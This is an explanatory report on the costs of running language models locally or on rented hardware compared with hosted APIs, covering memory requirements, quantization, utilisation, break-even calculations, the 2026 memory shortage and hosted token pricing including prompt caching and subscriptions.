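# Local or hosted AI: the economics of self-hosting models, and who benefits

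## Ways to get access to an AI model

Hosted AI runs on a company's computers, and people use it over the internet. Local AI runs on a device or server in the user's possession. Hosted AI is far more common. In *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*, a study of the software behind local AI, Lee, Li and Widder (2026) write that language models reach users "predominantly through cloud APIs" (interfaces to a provider's machines). Local AI became practical on ordinary computers in early 2023, when Meta released its LLaMA models and the programmer Georgi Gerganov wrote llama.cpp, a free program that could run them on a normal processor.

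A provider charges by the month or by usage. Self-hosting costs most up front, to buy the machine, and then takes electricity and someone's time for as long as the machine runs.

### What happens when a model answers

A language model consists mainly of numbers called parameters, or weights. During training, the developer's computers adjust the weights until the model predicts text well, and afterwards they stay fixed. PBS describes them as the encoded knowledge that the model learned during training. Anyone who has the weights, a program to do the arithmetic and a large enough machine can run the model. According to *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026), the models that developers publish for download range from less than 1 billion parameters to nearly 3 trillion.

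Inference is running a trained model to get answers. The model reads and writes text in tokens, each about three-quarters of an English word. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) divides inference into two phases. In the first, prefill, the chip processes all of the user's text in one pass, and its speed depends on how fast it can multiply. In the second, decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. During decode, fetching the model's weights takes longer than the multiplication, because a large model's weights do not fit inside the processor and the chip has to stream them from memory again for every token.

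For a model of 70 billion parameters at 16 bits each, a chip has to read 140 gigabytes (GB) of weights to produce one token, while everything else it moves comes to less than 1.4 GB, according to *Who Needs DRAM?* (2026). A 500-word answer is about 670 tokens, so it takes more than 90 terabytes of reading. A company that serves many people at once can share each pass over the weights among them, which is called batching, but a person running a model alone has no other users to share it with.

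### Why memory decides which models a machine can run

A machine needs enough memory to hold the weights, and the sum is simple:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Muse Glimmer, which Meta released in August 2026 for use on personal computers, has 29.6 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, the usual full precision, the weights need 29.6 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 59.2 billion bytes, or about 59 GB. No consumer graphics card has that much memory, according to Meta, as reported by Verdict. At 4 bits each, the weights need 14.8 GB, and the model fits on a good gaming card.

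Quantization stores a model's weights in fewer bits. Sixteen bits allow 65,536 patterns and four bits allow only 16. Models mostly still work at four bits because the usual formats give each small block of weights its own scale, so the 16 levels cover only the range that block needs. The scales take up space and the format keeps certain weights at higher precision, so files are larger than the number of weights times four bits. The smaller of the two text versions on Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* page is 16.8 GB, for cards with 24 GB of memory. Meta measured an average loss of 1.0% across 15 benchmarks for that version and 0.2% for a 19.7 GB one. Meta ran these tests itself, and an average can hide a bigger loss on a particular kind of task.

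Besides its weights, a running model keeps a key-value cache in memory, which stores intermediate results for every token in the conversation so far and grows with the length of the text. For Llama 3 8B, an older Meta model whose weights take 16 GB at full precision, Patel and Singh calculate a cache of about half a gigabyte at 4,000 tokens and 17.2 GB at 128,000, more than the weights themselves. Newer designs shrink the cache, and Meta puts it at a few gigabytes for Muse Glimmer even with four long conversations open.

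A company serving many users can share one copy of a model's weights among them. DeepSeek R1, a large Chinese model, has 670 GB of weights, and each user adds about 1 GB of cache at a conversation length of 32,000 tokens, according to *BOOST* (2026). Someone running the model alone still needs enough memory for all 670 GB of weights.

A device needs enough memory to hold a model, and the speed of that memory limits how fast the model can write. Since the chip must read all the weights for each token, the highest possible speed for a single user is roughly the memory's bandwidth (how many gigabytes it can deliver per second) divided by the size of the weights. Patel and Singh apply this to several devices. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, moves 3,350 GB per second, so a 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, which is 35 GB, cannot exceed 96 tokens per second on it. A flagship phone moves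 77 GB per second, which limits an 8-billion-parameter model to about 19 tokens per second. A modern desktop processor gets only about 50 GB per second from main memory, according to *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026), so the 16.8 GB version of Muse Glimmer could write at most three tokens, or about two words, per second on it.

The same file is pleasant to use on hardware with faster memory. Meta measured 74.9 tokens per second on Nvidia's RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card, and 23.7 on an Apple laptop with the M4 Max chip, though it used different software on each. Software can also raise the speed above the simple ceiling. Meta supplies a small second model that predicts up to 16 tokens ahead, and the main model checks these predictions in parallel, which raised the average speed on the RTX 5090 to 233.4 tokens per second.

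Expensive chips often fall well short of their peak memory bandwidth when they serve one person. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports single-user tests of four Nvidia chips running models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The H100 reached only 27% of its peak bandwidth, while the much cheaper L4 reached about 81%. The paper attributes the H100's shortfall to the time the computer's CPU takes to launch each step of the work. A buyer who pays for the fastest memory to serve one user may therefore use little of its bandwidth.

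Some of the largest models reduce the speed problem with a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a small part of the weights. *Kimi K3*, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters and activates 104 billion of them per token. At 4 bits, the chips would read only about 52 GB per token, but the whole model, about 1.4 TB, must still sit in memory because the next token may need a different part. Mistral, a French company, published the weights of its 1-trillion-parameter Large 4 in October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). That model needs about 500 GB at 4 bits.

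*A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues, 2025) gives hardware prices for models of these sizes at 8 bits per parameter. Models of about 30 billion parameters ran on one $2,000 RTX 5090. A 70-billion-parameter model needed one $15,000 data-centre card, and a trillion-parameter model needed sixteen of those cards, for $240,000. These are 2025 prices, but the cost rises steeply with size because larger models need more memory.

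### Seven arrangements

Several options fall between a free chat app and a rack of sixteen graphics cards. They differ in who owns the hardware, who maintains it, who receives the user's text and how the user pays.

| Arrangement | Owner of the hardware | Who does the administration | Who receives the user's text | How the user pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free or subscription app | The provider | The provider | The provider | Nothing, or a flat monthly fee |
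| API to a closed model | The provider or a cloud partner | The provider; the user maintains only the software that sends requests | The provider | Per token |
| API to an open-weight model at a third-party host | The host, or a cloud company behind it | The host | The host, and any intermediary that passes requests on | Per token |
| Open-weight model on rented chips | A cloud company | The user, sometimes with the cloud company's help | The user, on the cloud company's machine | Usually by the hour |
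| Open-weight model on an owned server | The user's organisation | The organisation's staff | The organisation | Purchase, electricity, staff time |
| Open-weight model on a personal computer | The user | The user | The user | Purchase, electricity, own time |
| Model built into a phone or browser | The user | The maker of the phone or browser | Nobody else, unless the feature passes a request to a server | In the price of the device, or nothing |

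When most people talk about "using AI", they mean using an app. An API (application programming interface) gives a company's own software access to the same sort of model, and the provider bills per million tokens. Apps and APIs are usually the only ways to use a closed model, which is available only through its owner's service or licensed partners. Fortune (2026), using data from the spending platform Ramp, reported that American businesses paid an effective 68 cents per million tokens by early September 2026, down from $1.15 in March.

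The provider receives the text in both cases, but the rules for using it differ. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, in its March 2026 version, states that ChatGPT trains on people's conversations unless they opt out. For business accounts and the API, OpenAI uses content to improve its models only if the customer chooses to share it. A company can therefore keep its text out of training by using the API, without buying any hardware. The text still goes to someone else's machine, though, which may be the main concern for a hospital or a law firm.

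A third-party host is a company that sells access to open-weight models it did not make. To the customer, this looks almost exactly like the API to a closed model, except that the customer pays the host instead of the model's developer. Services such as OpenRouter offer hundreds of models from dozens of providers through one interface.

Renting chips is the first arrangement in which the user chooses the machine and pays for it whether or not anyone sends a request. The amount of work left to the user varies. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes a managed version, in which the customer picks a cloud provider, a region and a type of chip, sees an hourly price, and leaves much of the upkeep to Hugging Face. Other users rent a bare machine and install everything themselves. Pan and colleagues call the next step on-premise deployment, in which an organisation runs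 models entirely in its own data centre or on its own specialised hardware.

When someone runs a model on a personal computer, the same person buys the computer, maintains the system and uses it. The software has become much easier to use. Ollama and LM Studio, two popular programs built on llama.cpp, download a model and run it.

A phone's maker chooses, installs and updates its built-in model, so the user doesn't have to. These models are small. Apple's has roughly 3 billion parameters, and Patel and Singh found that flagship phones from Samsung, Google and Motorola could run models of up to about 4 billion parameters, which take up about 2 GB when stored at 4 bits per parameter. Apple sends harder requests to its own servers, so the text sometimes leaves the device. A browser maker can similarly manage a model that the browser downloads to the user's computer.

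### Open-weight and self-hosted are separate choices

An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download and run under the terms of its licence, though some licences restrict commercial use. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open source requires more, including the recipe for the model's training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included this recipe.

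A model is open-weight if its developer has published its weights, whoever runs it. A self-hosted model is run by the user or the user's organisation, on hardware they own or rent. It is local if the hardware is also in the user's possession, so a model on rented chips is self-hosted but not local.

People often confuse using an open-weight model with self-hosting it, partly because advocates of open models do. In an August 2026 open letter, Microsoft (2026) described open-weight models as ones that anyone can "download, inspect, modify, and run on their own infrastructure". Anyone may do this, but most users do not. The clearest evidence comes from Vercel, a company whose gateway passes requests from its customers' software to many AI providers. According to figures that Gillin cites, open-weight models' share of the tokens on that gateway rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026.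 All of that use was hosted. Customers switched to open-weight models without buying hardware, and they did so because the models were cheaper. In June 2026, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026), open-weight models handled 29% of the tokens for under 4% of the spending. One gateway that serves software developers cannot represent the whole market, but it does show that people can get the low price of an open model without running it themselves.

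A model can also run locally without being open. Apple's phone model runs on the device, but Apple does not publish it for people to run elsewhere. Muse Glimmer is available both as a file to run on one's own machine and as a hosted service. So a fair test of self-hosting compares its cost with the cheapest host's price for the same open model, as well as with the price of a famous closed one. Comparisons that leave out the hosted open model make self-hosting look like a better deal than it is.

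Three groups face this choice. Companies have many users, often have staff who can run servers, and may have to keep customers' information confidential. Technically skilled individuals can administer a machine themselves, but usually have only their own requests to run on it. The general public uses whatever comes with an app or a phone and does not want to administer anything. Which arrangement leaves each group better off depends largely on utilisation, the share of a machine's capacity that does useful work over time, and on how far the models the group can afford to run fall short of the best hosted ones.

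## What a token costs on hardware you run yourself

A chip costs about the same for an hour whether it writes one answer in that time or ten thousand. The cost of a token on self-hosted hardware therefore depends on how many tokens share the hour:

cost per million tokens = hourly cost × 1,000,000 ÷ (tokens per hour at full load × utilisation)

The hourly cost of a rented chip is its rental price. For an owned machine, it is the purchase price divided by the machine's working life in hours, plus electricity and the time spent maintaining it. The number of tokens per hour at full load depends on the chip, the model and the software. Each token costs twice as much at 50% utilisation as at full load, and four times as much at 25%.

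Patil (2026), in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, measured each of these quantities on a machine with two Nvidia H100 chips, rented from Microsoft's Azure cloud at $6.98 an hour per chip. Patil is an engineer at the American insurer GEICO but did the research independently. Running Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, one chip produced at most 6,238 tokens per second, or about 22.5 million an hour, which works out to 31 cents per million tokens. When Patil sent the same chip only one request per second, each for a 256-token answer, it produced 255 tokens per second, 4% of its maximum. The rent stayed the same, so a million tokens cost $7.60.

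### Why an idle chip makes tokens expensive

Batching lets many conversations share each read of the model's weights. The serving program (Patil's main tests used vLLM, which is free) computes the next token for every request in progress in a single pass. New requests join the batch as finished ones leave. With fifty conversations in the batch, each read produces fifty tokens instead of one.

The batch size is the number of requests in progress. According to Little's law, a rule from queueing theory, this equals the number arriving per second times the seconds each one takes. When one request arrived per second and answers took less than two seconds, Patil's chip had fewer than two requests to combine on average. At 25 arrivals per second, each answer took longer, but the chip generated about 5,300 tokens per second in total, roughly 20 times as many for the same rent.

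These are Patil's results for Llama 3.1 8B on one H100. The cost is per million output tokens and includes processing the prompts.

| Requests per second | Utilisation | Cost per million output tokens | Median wait for the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | $7.60 | 0.04 seconds |
| 5 | 20% | $1.54 | 0.04 seconds |
| 10 | 39% | $0.79 | 0.05 seconds |
| 25 | 85% | $0.37 | 0.11 seconds |
| 50 | 98% | $0.32 | 0.42 seconds |
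| 100 | 100% | $0.31 | 2.6 seconds |
| 200 | 100% | $0.31 | 3.7 seconds |

Above 50 requests per second, extra traffic barely lowered the cost per token, because the chip was already full and new requests had to queue. A service whose users are waiting for replies cannot run at that load. Patil calculated the cost of ensuring that 99% of users see the first token within 0.3 seconds and later ones at intervals of no more than 0.05 seconds. Depending on the model, the cheapest way to meet this target cost 13% to 91% more than the full-load price.

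Across three models, each run at 16 and 8 bits per parameter, costs on the same type of chip ranged from $0.21 to $15.25 per million output tokens. The lowest was for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, on one fully loaded chip, and the highest was for Mixtral 8x7B, which needed two chips, at one request per second. The gap was smaller for any single model, which cost 17.5 to 36.3 times as much per token at one request per second as at full load.

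The 8-bit version of Qwen3, which was the cheapest at full load, had the 36-fold penalty. At one request per second, every model that fits on one chip cost about $7.60, since the chip generates only as many tokens as people request. Quantization and a more efficient model design lower the cost per token on a busy chip, but they do almost nothing when the chip is mostly idle.

The size of the penalty depends on the set-up. Patil used random text as prompts and switched off prompt caching, which reuses work on repeated input. With caching on and prompts that shared their opening lines, costs fell by 20–22% at 100 requests per second but did not change at ten or fewer. Irregular arrivals moved the cost by less than 1% in the one configuration Patil tested. With a different serving program, the gap for Llama 3.1 8B was 12-fold instead of 24-fold. On the older Nvidia A100, which rents for $3.67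 an hour, the gaps ranged from 7-fold to 11-fold. With vLLM at full load, a token cost from 0% to about 70% more on the A100 than on the H100, depending on the model and its precision. At one request per second, a token cost only about half as much on the A100 as on the H100, so the cheaper, slower chip is the better choice for low traffic.

Azure rents the two H100s together for $13.96 an hour, so the $6.98 figure applies only if someone else is using the second one. A firm that runs a model on one chip and has nobody to share the other with would pay twice as much per token.

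Patil also compared these costs with the list prices of closed models. Mixtral at one request per second cost $15.25 per million output tokens, slightly more than the $15 that Anthropic charged for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in June 2026. This comparison is unfair to self-hosting because Patil's figure also covers two input tokens for every output token. Anthropic bills for input separately at $3 per million, so the same work through the API would have cost $21. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 is far more capable than Mixtral, and few buyers would treat the two as substitutes.

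One request per second, a lot for most organisations, adds up to 86,400 requests and about 22 million output tokens a day. Pan and colleagues, whose study comes next, put a small firm's use at under 10 million tokens a month. For a firm using 10 million, renting Patil's H100 around the clock would cost about $5,000 a month, or $500 per million tokens. Renting it only for 160 office hours would still cost about $112 per million. *When "Cheaper" LLM Hosting Gets Expensive* compares self-hosting to renting a car, which pays off on a two-week road trip but is wasteful for one grocery run.

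*From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in security operations centres, the teams that investigate possible attacks on an organisation's computers. The paper considers a centre that receives 1,000 alerts a day, close to the volume at the largest organisations. Only about 208 of them reach a human analyst who might use the model. At typical volumes, renting the chips cost more than the analyst time the model saved. The calculation leaves out batching, so it overstates how many chips a busy centre needs. But even with batching, a centre needs enough chips to hold one copy of the model, and it pays for them around the clock.

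### When a bought machine pays for itself

A buyer usually wants to know the break-even point, when the machine has cost as much as the service it replaced. In September 2025, Pan and colleagues published formulas for this:

monthly API bill = tokens per month × (⅓ × input price + ⅔ × output price)

break-even in months = hardware price ÷ (monthly API bill − monthly electricity)

The number of tokens per month is what the machine can generate at full speed during working hours. Pan and colleagues applied the formulas to nine open-weight models and the prices of five closed ones. (They report 54 scenarios, but their results table has 45, one for each pairing of an open model with a closed one.) Models of up to about 30 billion parameters paid back the cost of their hardware in 0.3 to 3 months, medium-sized models in 2.3 to 34 months, and large ones in 4.3 to 69.3 months.

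The ranges are wide because the closed models' prices differ so much. The largest model, Kimi K2, needs $240,000 of hardware. That hardware would pay for itself in 8.7 months if the model replaced Claude Opus 4, which cost $75 per million output tokens, and in almost six years if it replaced GPT-5, which cost $10.

The results for small models make self-hosting look like an obvious bargain, so it is worth going through one of them. EXAONE 4.0, a model with 32 billion parameters, runs on one RTX 5090 graphics card, which Pan and colleagues price at $2,000. At 200 tokens per second it can write 126.7 million tokens a month. That takes 176 hours, though the paper gives the working month as 160. GPT-5 charged $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, so the same tokens would have cost:

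42.2 × $1.25 + 84.5 × $10 = $897 a month

The card draws 575 watts. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity costs about $15 a month. Dividing $2,000 by $882 gives 2.3 months.

To achieve this, the card has to generate tokens at full speed throughout every working day. Pan and colleagues put small firms below 10 million tokens a month, which is 8% of what the card can generate, but give the same break-even time of up to three months for them. At 10 million tokens, the GPT-5 bill is $71 a month. With electricity at about $1.20 a month, a $2,000 card takes 29 months to pay for itself. At $5,000, closer to what the card cost in autumn 2026, it takes 72 months, longer than many buyers would keep it.

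The first formula also contains an error. Pan and colleagues call a 2:1 ratio of input to output tokens typical of real workloads, but their formula counts two output tokens for every input token. Output tokens cost more, so the error inflates the bill that the card replaces. With the ratio corrected, the GPT-5 bill for 10 million tokens falls to $42, and the $2,000 card takes 49 months to pay for itself.

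The choice of hosted model to compare against matters even more. Pan and colleagues compare their open-weight models only with closed ones, and their price table gives no third-party host's price for the same open models. A firm that needs only a 32-billion-parameter model can buy it by the token from such a host. The average of 68 cents per million tokens that American businesses paid in early September 2026 is a high estimate of the price, because it includes closed models, which cost far more than open-weight ones on Vercel's gateway.

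| Tokens per month | What the card replaces | Monthly bill avoided | Break-even, $2,000 card | Break-even, $5,000 card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 126.7 million | GPT-5, two-thirds output | $897 | 2.3 months | 5.7 months |
| 126.7 million | GPT-5, one-third output | $528 | 3.9 months | 9.8 months |
| 126.7 million | Hosted model at $0.68 | $86 | 28 months | 70 months |
| 10 million | GPT-5, two-thirds output | $71 | 29 months | 72 months |
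| 10 million | GPT-5, one-third output | $42 | 49 months | 124 months |
| 10 million | Hosted model at $0.68 | $7 | 30 years | 74 years |

For a small firm that would otherwise use a hosted open model, the payback period is too long to be useful. Even a firm that keeps the card busy throughout working hours needs more than two years to recover its cost at the 2025 hardware price, and nearly six years at $5,000. If the hosted price drops to 20 cents per million tokens, the busy firm with the $5,000 card needs about 41 years. Below 12 cents, the firm never breaks even, because the electricity to generate a million tokens on this card costs about that much.

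The formula also assumes that the price of the hosted service stays constant. But the average price American businesses paid fell by about 8% a month between March and early September 2026. If the bill a card replaces shrinks by 8% every month, the total savings will only be about 12 times the first month's. A card that needs much more than a year to break even at today's price would then never pay for itself. The fall probably reflects businesses moving to cheaper models as well as price cuts, and it may not continue. Even so, a calculation over several years should allow for some decline.

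Pan and colleagues list personnel among the running costs but omit it from their formula, leaving staffing and maintenance for a later version. The omission determines whether a small firm saves money, because its saving against GPT-5 is at most $70 a month. Casoria and colleagues put an hour of a mid-level security analyst's time at $78, including benefits and payroll taxes, so spending one hour a month on the machine would use up the whole saving.

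At 8 bits per parameter, the example's 32-billion-parameter model would fill the card's 32 GB of memory and leave no room for the key-value cache, so a buyer would have to store the model in fewer bits. The 200 tokens per second is also a rate for several simultaneous users. On the same card, Muse Glimmer, which is nearly the same size, gave one user about 75 tokens per second without its small helper model.

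The study's arithmetic does hold for a buyer with a large, steady workload who would otherwise pay a closed model's price. Work that can wait, such as summarising an archive overnight, suits an owned card best because it keeps the card busy when nobody is at a desk. A $5,000 card running day and night could generate about 525 million tokens a month. With its price spread over three years, each million tokens would cost about 38 cents, including electricity. At 10 million tokens a month, each million would cost about $14.

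### The memory shortage of 2026

Pan and colleagues assumed an RTX 5090 cost $2,000, its launch price. By late 2026, buyers could not count on getting one even for $4,000, mainly because of a shortage of DRAM, the working memory in computers, phones and graphics cards.

A few large manufacturers make most of the world's DRAM and can shift capacity between types. AI data centres need a great deal of it, both in ordinary server modules and in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast kind that sits next to AI chips. Servers are also the more profitable market. This limits the supply of memory for graphics cards, according to the market research firm TrendForce, cited in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026). AI chips drive most of the demand for GDDR7, the type current cards use, but manufacturers make little of it because they give their most advanced production lines to server memory. They are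 also phasing out GDDR6, the older type that card makers might have gone back to.

Contract prices for DRAM rose by about 80% in the second quarter of 2026 and 40% in the third, according to Eastmoney's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026), which relays figures that TrendForce gathered from several reports. TrendForce itself forecasts a further rise of 10–15% for conventional DRAM in the fourth quarter. Together these rises would nearly triple the price in nine months.

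DRAM supply may get worse for ordinary buyers. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, reports that industry sources expect supply from the leading manufacturers to shrink by 30% to 50% over the next two to three quarters, while TrendForce expects total shipments to keep growing. Both could be right if manufacturers are selling more to data centres and much less to everyone else, which would fit TrendForce's warning that PC supply may shrink in 2027.

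Graphics cards became more expensive all year, and the price of the RTX 5090 rose fastest. It has the most memory of any consumer card, which makes it the most useful for local AI. In August, *GPU prices keep surging in 2026* (Bendle, 2026) attributed the high prices of current cards to rising memory costs and a lack of sale discounts. *GPU prices are now 28% above MSRP on average* (Connor, 2026) reported that at the start of September, graphics cards sold for an average of 28% above list price across ten countries, and the RTX 5090 for 136% above. TechSpot reported the card's price in dollars at around the same time in *A standard RTX 5090 now costs $5,090* (2026).

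By early November, graphics cards cost 35% more than three months before, according to TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026). TechSpot records the cheapest card in stock in each country, so most buyers pay more than its figures. Some sellers ask far more for the RTX 5090. The headline of TechRadar's *Nvidia RTX 6000 rumor points to a 2027 launch* describes the card as "hitting $9,000", though so few are on sale that this price may come from one or two listings. TechRadar's *Can Nvidia's RTX 5090 GPU get even more expensive?* reports that Nvidia has denied discontinuing the card and that XMG raised its prices for laptops with the mobile version.

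The next card down, the RTX 5080, has also risen in price. Stockton (2026), in *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 prices hit $2,000*, reported in late October that it had doubled from its $999 launch price. The $2,000 that Pan and colleagues budgeted for a card with 32 GB of memory now buys one with 16 GB, which cannot hold even the smaller 16.8 GB version of Muse Glimmer.

Professional cards have become more expensive too. Wccftech (2026) reported a price of $13,250 for Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card with 96 GB of memory, more than 50% above its earlier price. That is about $138 per gigabyte, compared with about $159 for an RTX 5090 at $5,090 and $62 at the 5090's launch price. The shortage especially affects desktop machines bought to run large models, because memory is most of what their buyers pay for.

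Companies that sell hosted AI also pay more for memory. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory and flash storage will take 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. But these companies spread the cost over far more tokens than someone buying a single card, because they can fill their chips with many customers' requests. They also buy under long-term contracts that can cap the price, unlike someone buying a graphics card in a shop. Yicai's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026) reports that North American cloud companies signed multi-year agreements and then ordered more server memory, and that contracts with a price ceiling cover nearly half of all DRAM purchases.

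Waiting for memory prices to fall is unlikely to help much in the next year. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports that TrendForce expects smaller increases in each half of 2027 and no fall in any quarter. If the forecast is right, conventional DRAM will cost between 8% and 31% more at the end of 2027 than at the end of 2026. Another research firm, Counterpoint, expects prices to stabilise around the middle of the year.

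Rising prices help people who already own the hardware. Pan and colleagues' formula leaves out resale value, but someone who bought an RTX 5090 at launch could have used it for over a year and then sold it in autumn 2026 for more than twice the purchase price. Someone who pays $5,000 for a card during a shortage risks losing much of that value when supply recovers.

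## How hosted services price the same token

A provider's chips cost money while they sit idle, just as a customer's do. Most providers can still generate a token for less than their customers could, mainly because they have enough users to keep the chips busy. How much of that saving reaches the customer depends on the provider's margin and on whether other providers host the same model.

### Why providers' tokens cost less to make

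Demand from many people is steadier than demand from a few. Suppose requests arrive at random and a service has four in progress on average. A common rule is to keep room for the average plus three times its square root, to handle busy moments. The service then needs room for 10 requests, so its machine is 40% busy on average. With 400 requests in progress, it needs room for 460 and is 87% busy. With 40,000, it needs room for 40,600 and is almost full. Real requests are less random, since people in one country work similar hours, but a provider with customers on several continents can fill its quiet hours more easily than a firm with one office.

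*Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, models a rack of 72 linked Nvidia chips running Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. The rack takes 0.87 milliseconds to read the model's 500 GB of weights, and each extra user in the batch adds about 0.0005 milliseconds. A pass through the model for 870 users therefore takes only 1.5 times as long as a pass for one. Beyond 870 users, the chips run out of arithmetic capacity, and adding more only slows everyone down.

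These figures assume prompts of 8,000 tokens. At 25,000, which is typical for coding agents, the limit falls to about 130 people. Real chips also produce less than the model estimates. After comparing the model with 111 test runs, Epoch AI cut the rack's estimated output from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens per second.

Some of the providers' advantage comes from engineering. While a chip is writing answers, much of its arithmetic capacity is idle, so providers use it to start processing the next users' prompts. Long conversations can fill the chips' fast memory. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, describes how the software then has to move the conversations' key-value caches to ordinary memory or disk and back without delaying anyone. Free programs can do much of this too, but someone has to set them up and tune them, and a provider spreads that person's salary over billions of tokens.

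Providers also buy computing on a larger scale than their customers. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on it in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. In *AI bill shock*, written for the consultancy Analysys Mason, Allen (2026) concludes that customers would find it very hard to produce the same output more cheaply themselves.

### Margins and models with one seller

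A provider's gross margin is the share of the price left after the cost of running the model. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI earns 50% on its GPT models. *The Subsidized AGI Economy* (Cuofano, 2026) reports that SemiAnalysis assumed 75% for API sales in its study of subscriptions. Neither figure comes from the companies' accounts. The customer pays twice the cost of running the model at a 50% margin, and four times the cost at 75%.

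A self-hoster avoids this margin but usually loses more to idle time. At low traffic, Patil measured a penalty far larger than even a fourfold mark-up.

A customer who finds a closed model too expensive cannot look for a cheaper seller and has to choose a different model. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), its price list from the end of August, puts Claude Opus 4.8 at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens on Anthropic's own API. The price is the same on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Keeping the processing in the United States adds 10%.

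### Prices per token

Providers charge several times more per output token than per input token, because writing an answer takes more chip time than reading a prompt of the same length. The table gives list prices in dollars. The closed-model prices date from autumn 2026 and come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and *Pricing*, an OpenAI help page, and IntuitionLabs (2025), which updated its figures in December 2026. The open-weight prices date from mid-2026 and come from *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (Peng, Lin and Lee, 2026).

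| Model | Weights | Input, per million | Output, per million | 2 million input and 1 million output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | $10.00 | $50.00 | $70.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed | $8.00 | $40.00 | $56.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | $4.00 | $20.00 | $28.00 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Closed | $2.00 | $10.00 | $14.00 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $1.40 | $4.40 | $7.20 |
| MiniMax M3 | Open | $0.30 | $1.20 | $1.80 |
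| Claude Haiku 5.5 (prompts up to 100,000 tokens) | Closed | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.70 |

Customers who can wait pay half price at both Anthropic and OpenAI for batch jobs, which the provider runs when it has spare capacity. Customers in a hurry can pay double for a fast mode, which for Fable 5.2 is up to 2.5 times as fast. OpenAI also charges more for very long prompts. Once a prompt to GPT-6 Astra passes 272,000 tokens, the whole request costs twice as much for input and 1.5 times as much for output. The largest customers negotiate, and Anthropic offers them incentives for committing to a level of spending.

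### Prompt caching

If a request begins with the same text as an earlier one, the provider can load the stored key-value cache for that text instead of recomputing it. The repeated text must come at the start of the prompt, so software that uses caching puts its fixed instructions first and new material last.

For most of its models, Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to write text to a five-minute cache and twice the normal price for a one-hour cache. Reading the cached text costs a tenth of the normal price. The five-minute cache saves money the first time the text is reused, since one write and one read cost 1.35 times the normal price, while sending the text twice without caching costs twice the normal price. The one-hour cache saves money from the second reuse.

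Suppose a company sends Claude Opus 4.8 10 million input tokens. Without caching they cost $50. If 99% of them are cache reads at $0.50 per million and the rest are cache writes at $6.25, the bill is:

9.9 × $0.50 + 0.1 × $6.25 = $5.58

As a batch job, the same input would cost $2.79.

Agents gain the most from this. An agent is a program in which a model works through a task in steps, such as reading a file, changing it and running a test. The model retains nothing between requests, so the agent resends the whole history at every step, or turn. A task takes 20 to 100 turns, according to a talk by the testing firm Artificial Analysis summarised in Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*.

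Consider an agent that starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and files and adds 2,000 tokens at each step. Over 50 steps it sends:

50 × 20,000 + 2,000 × (50 × 49 ÷ 2) = 3.45 million tokens

Only 118,000 of these tokens are new. At Opus 4.8's rates, the input costs $17.25 without caching and $2.40 with it. Over 100 steps the agent would send 11.9 million tokens, more than three times as many, because it resends a growing history at each step. If the user pauses after step 50 and the cache expires, the next request has to write the whole history to the cache again, which costs about 74 cents instead of 6.

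Cache hit rates in real use can come close to the 99% in the first example. Peng and colleagues recorded a 99.3% hit rate for one developer's coding agent, which cut the average price by 88.6%, to 57 cents per million tokens. Caching probably also helps explain why American businesses paid an average of only 68 cents per million tokens in September, when the best models' list prices were many times higher. Break-even calculations that use list prices, like Pan and colleagues', can therefore greatly overstate the API bill of a company that mostly runs agents.

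Newer models have even larger discounts. Cache reads for Fable 5.2 cost $0.20 per million, a fortieth of the normal input price, and claudefa.st, a site about Claude, lists the same $0.20 for Opus 5.5. At these rates the 10 million tokens in the example would cost $2.48 on Opus 5.5. On Fable 5.2 they would cost $2.98, if cache writes still cost 1.25 times the input price. Fable's list price is twice that of Opus 5.5, but Fable costs only about 20% more for heavily cached input.

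Self-hosters can use caching too, but Patil's tests showed that it saves them money only when there are enough other requests to fill the chip time it frees.

### Flat subscriptions and their limits

A subscription has a fixed price up to a usage limit. Claude's individual plans cost $20, $100 and $200 a month in early December 2026, according to IntuitionLabs. Plans like these are far cheaper than the API for people who use agents heavily.

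In June 2026, SemiAnalysis bought every paid plan from OpenAI and Anthropic, ran long coding tasks on each until it reached the weekly limit, and worked out what the tokens would have cost through the API, according to Tom's Guide's *'The math doesn't work'*. TechSpot reports that OpenAI's $200 plan delivered up to $14,000 of usage a month at API prices, and Anthropic's about $8,000.

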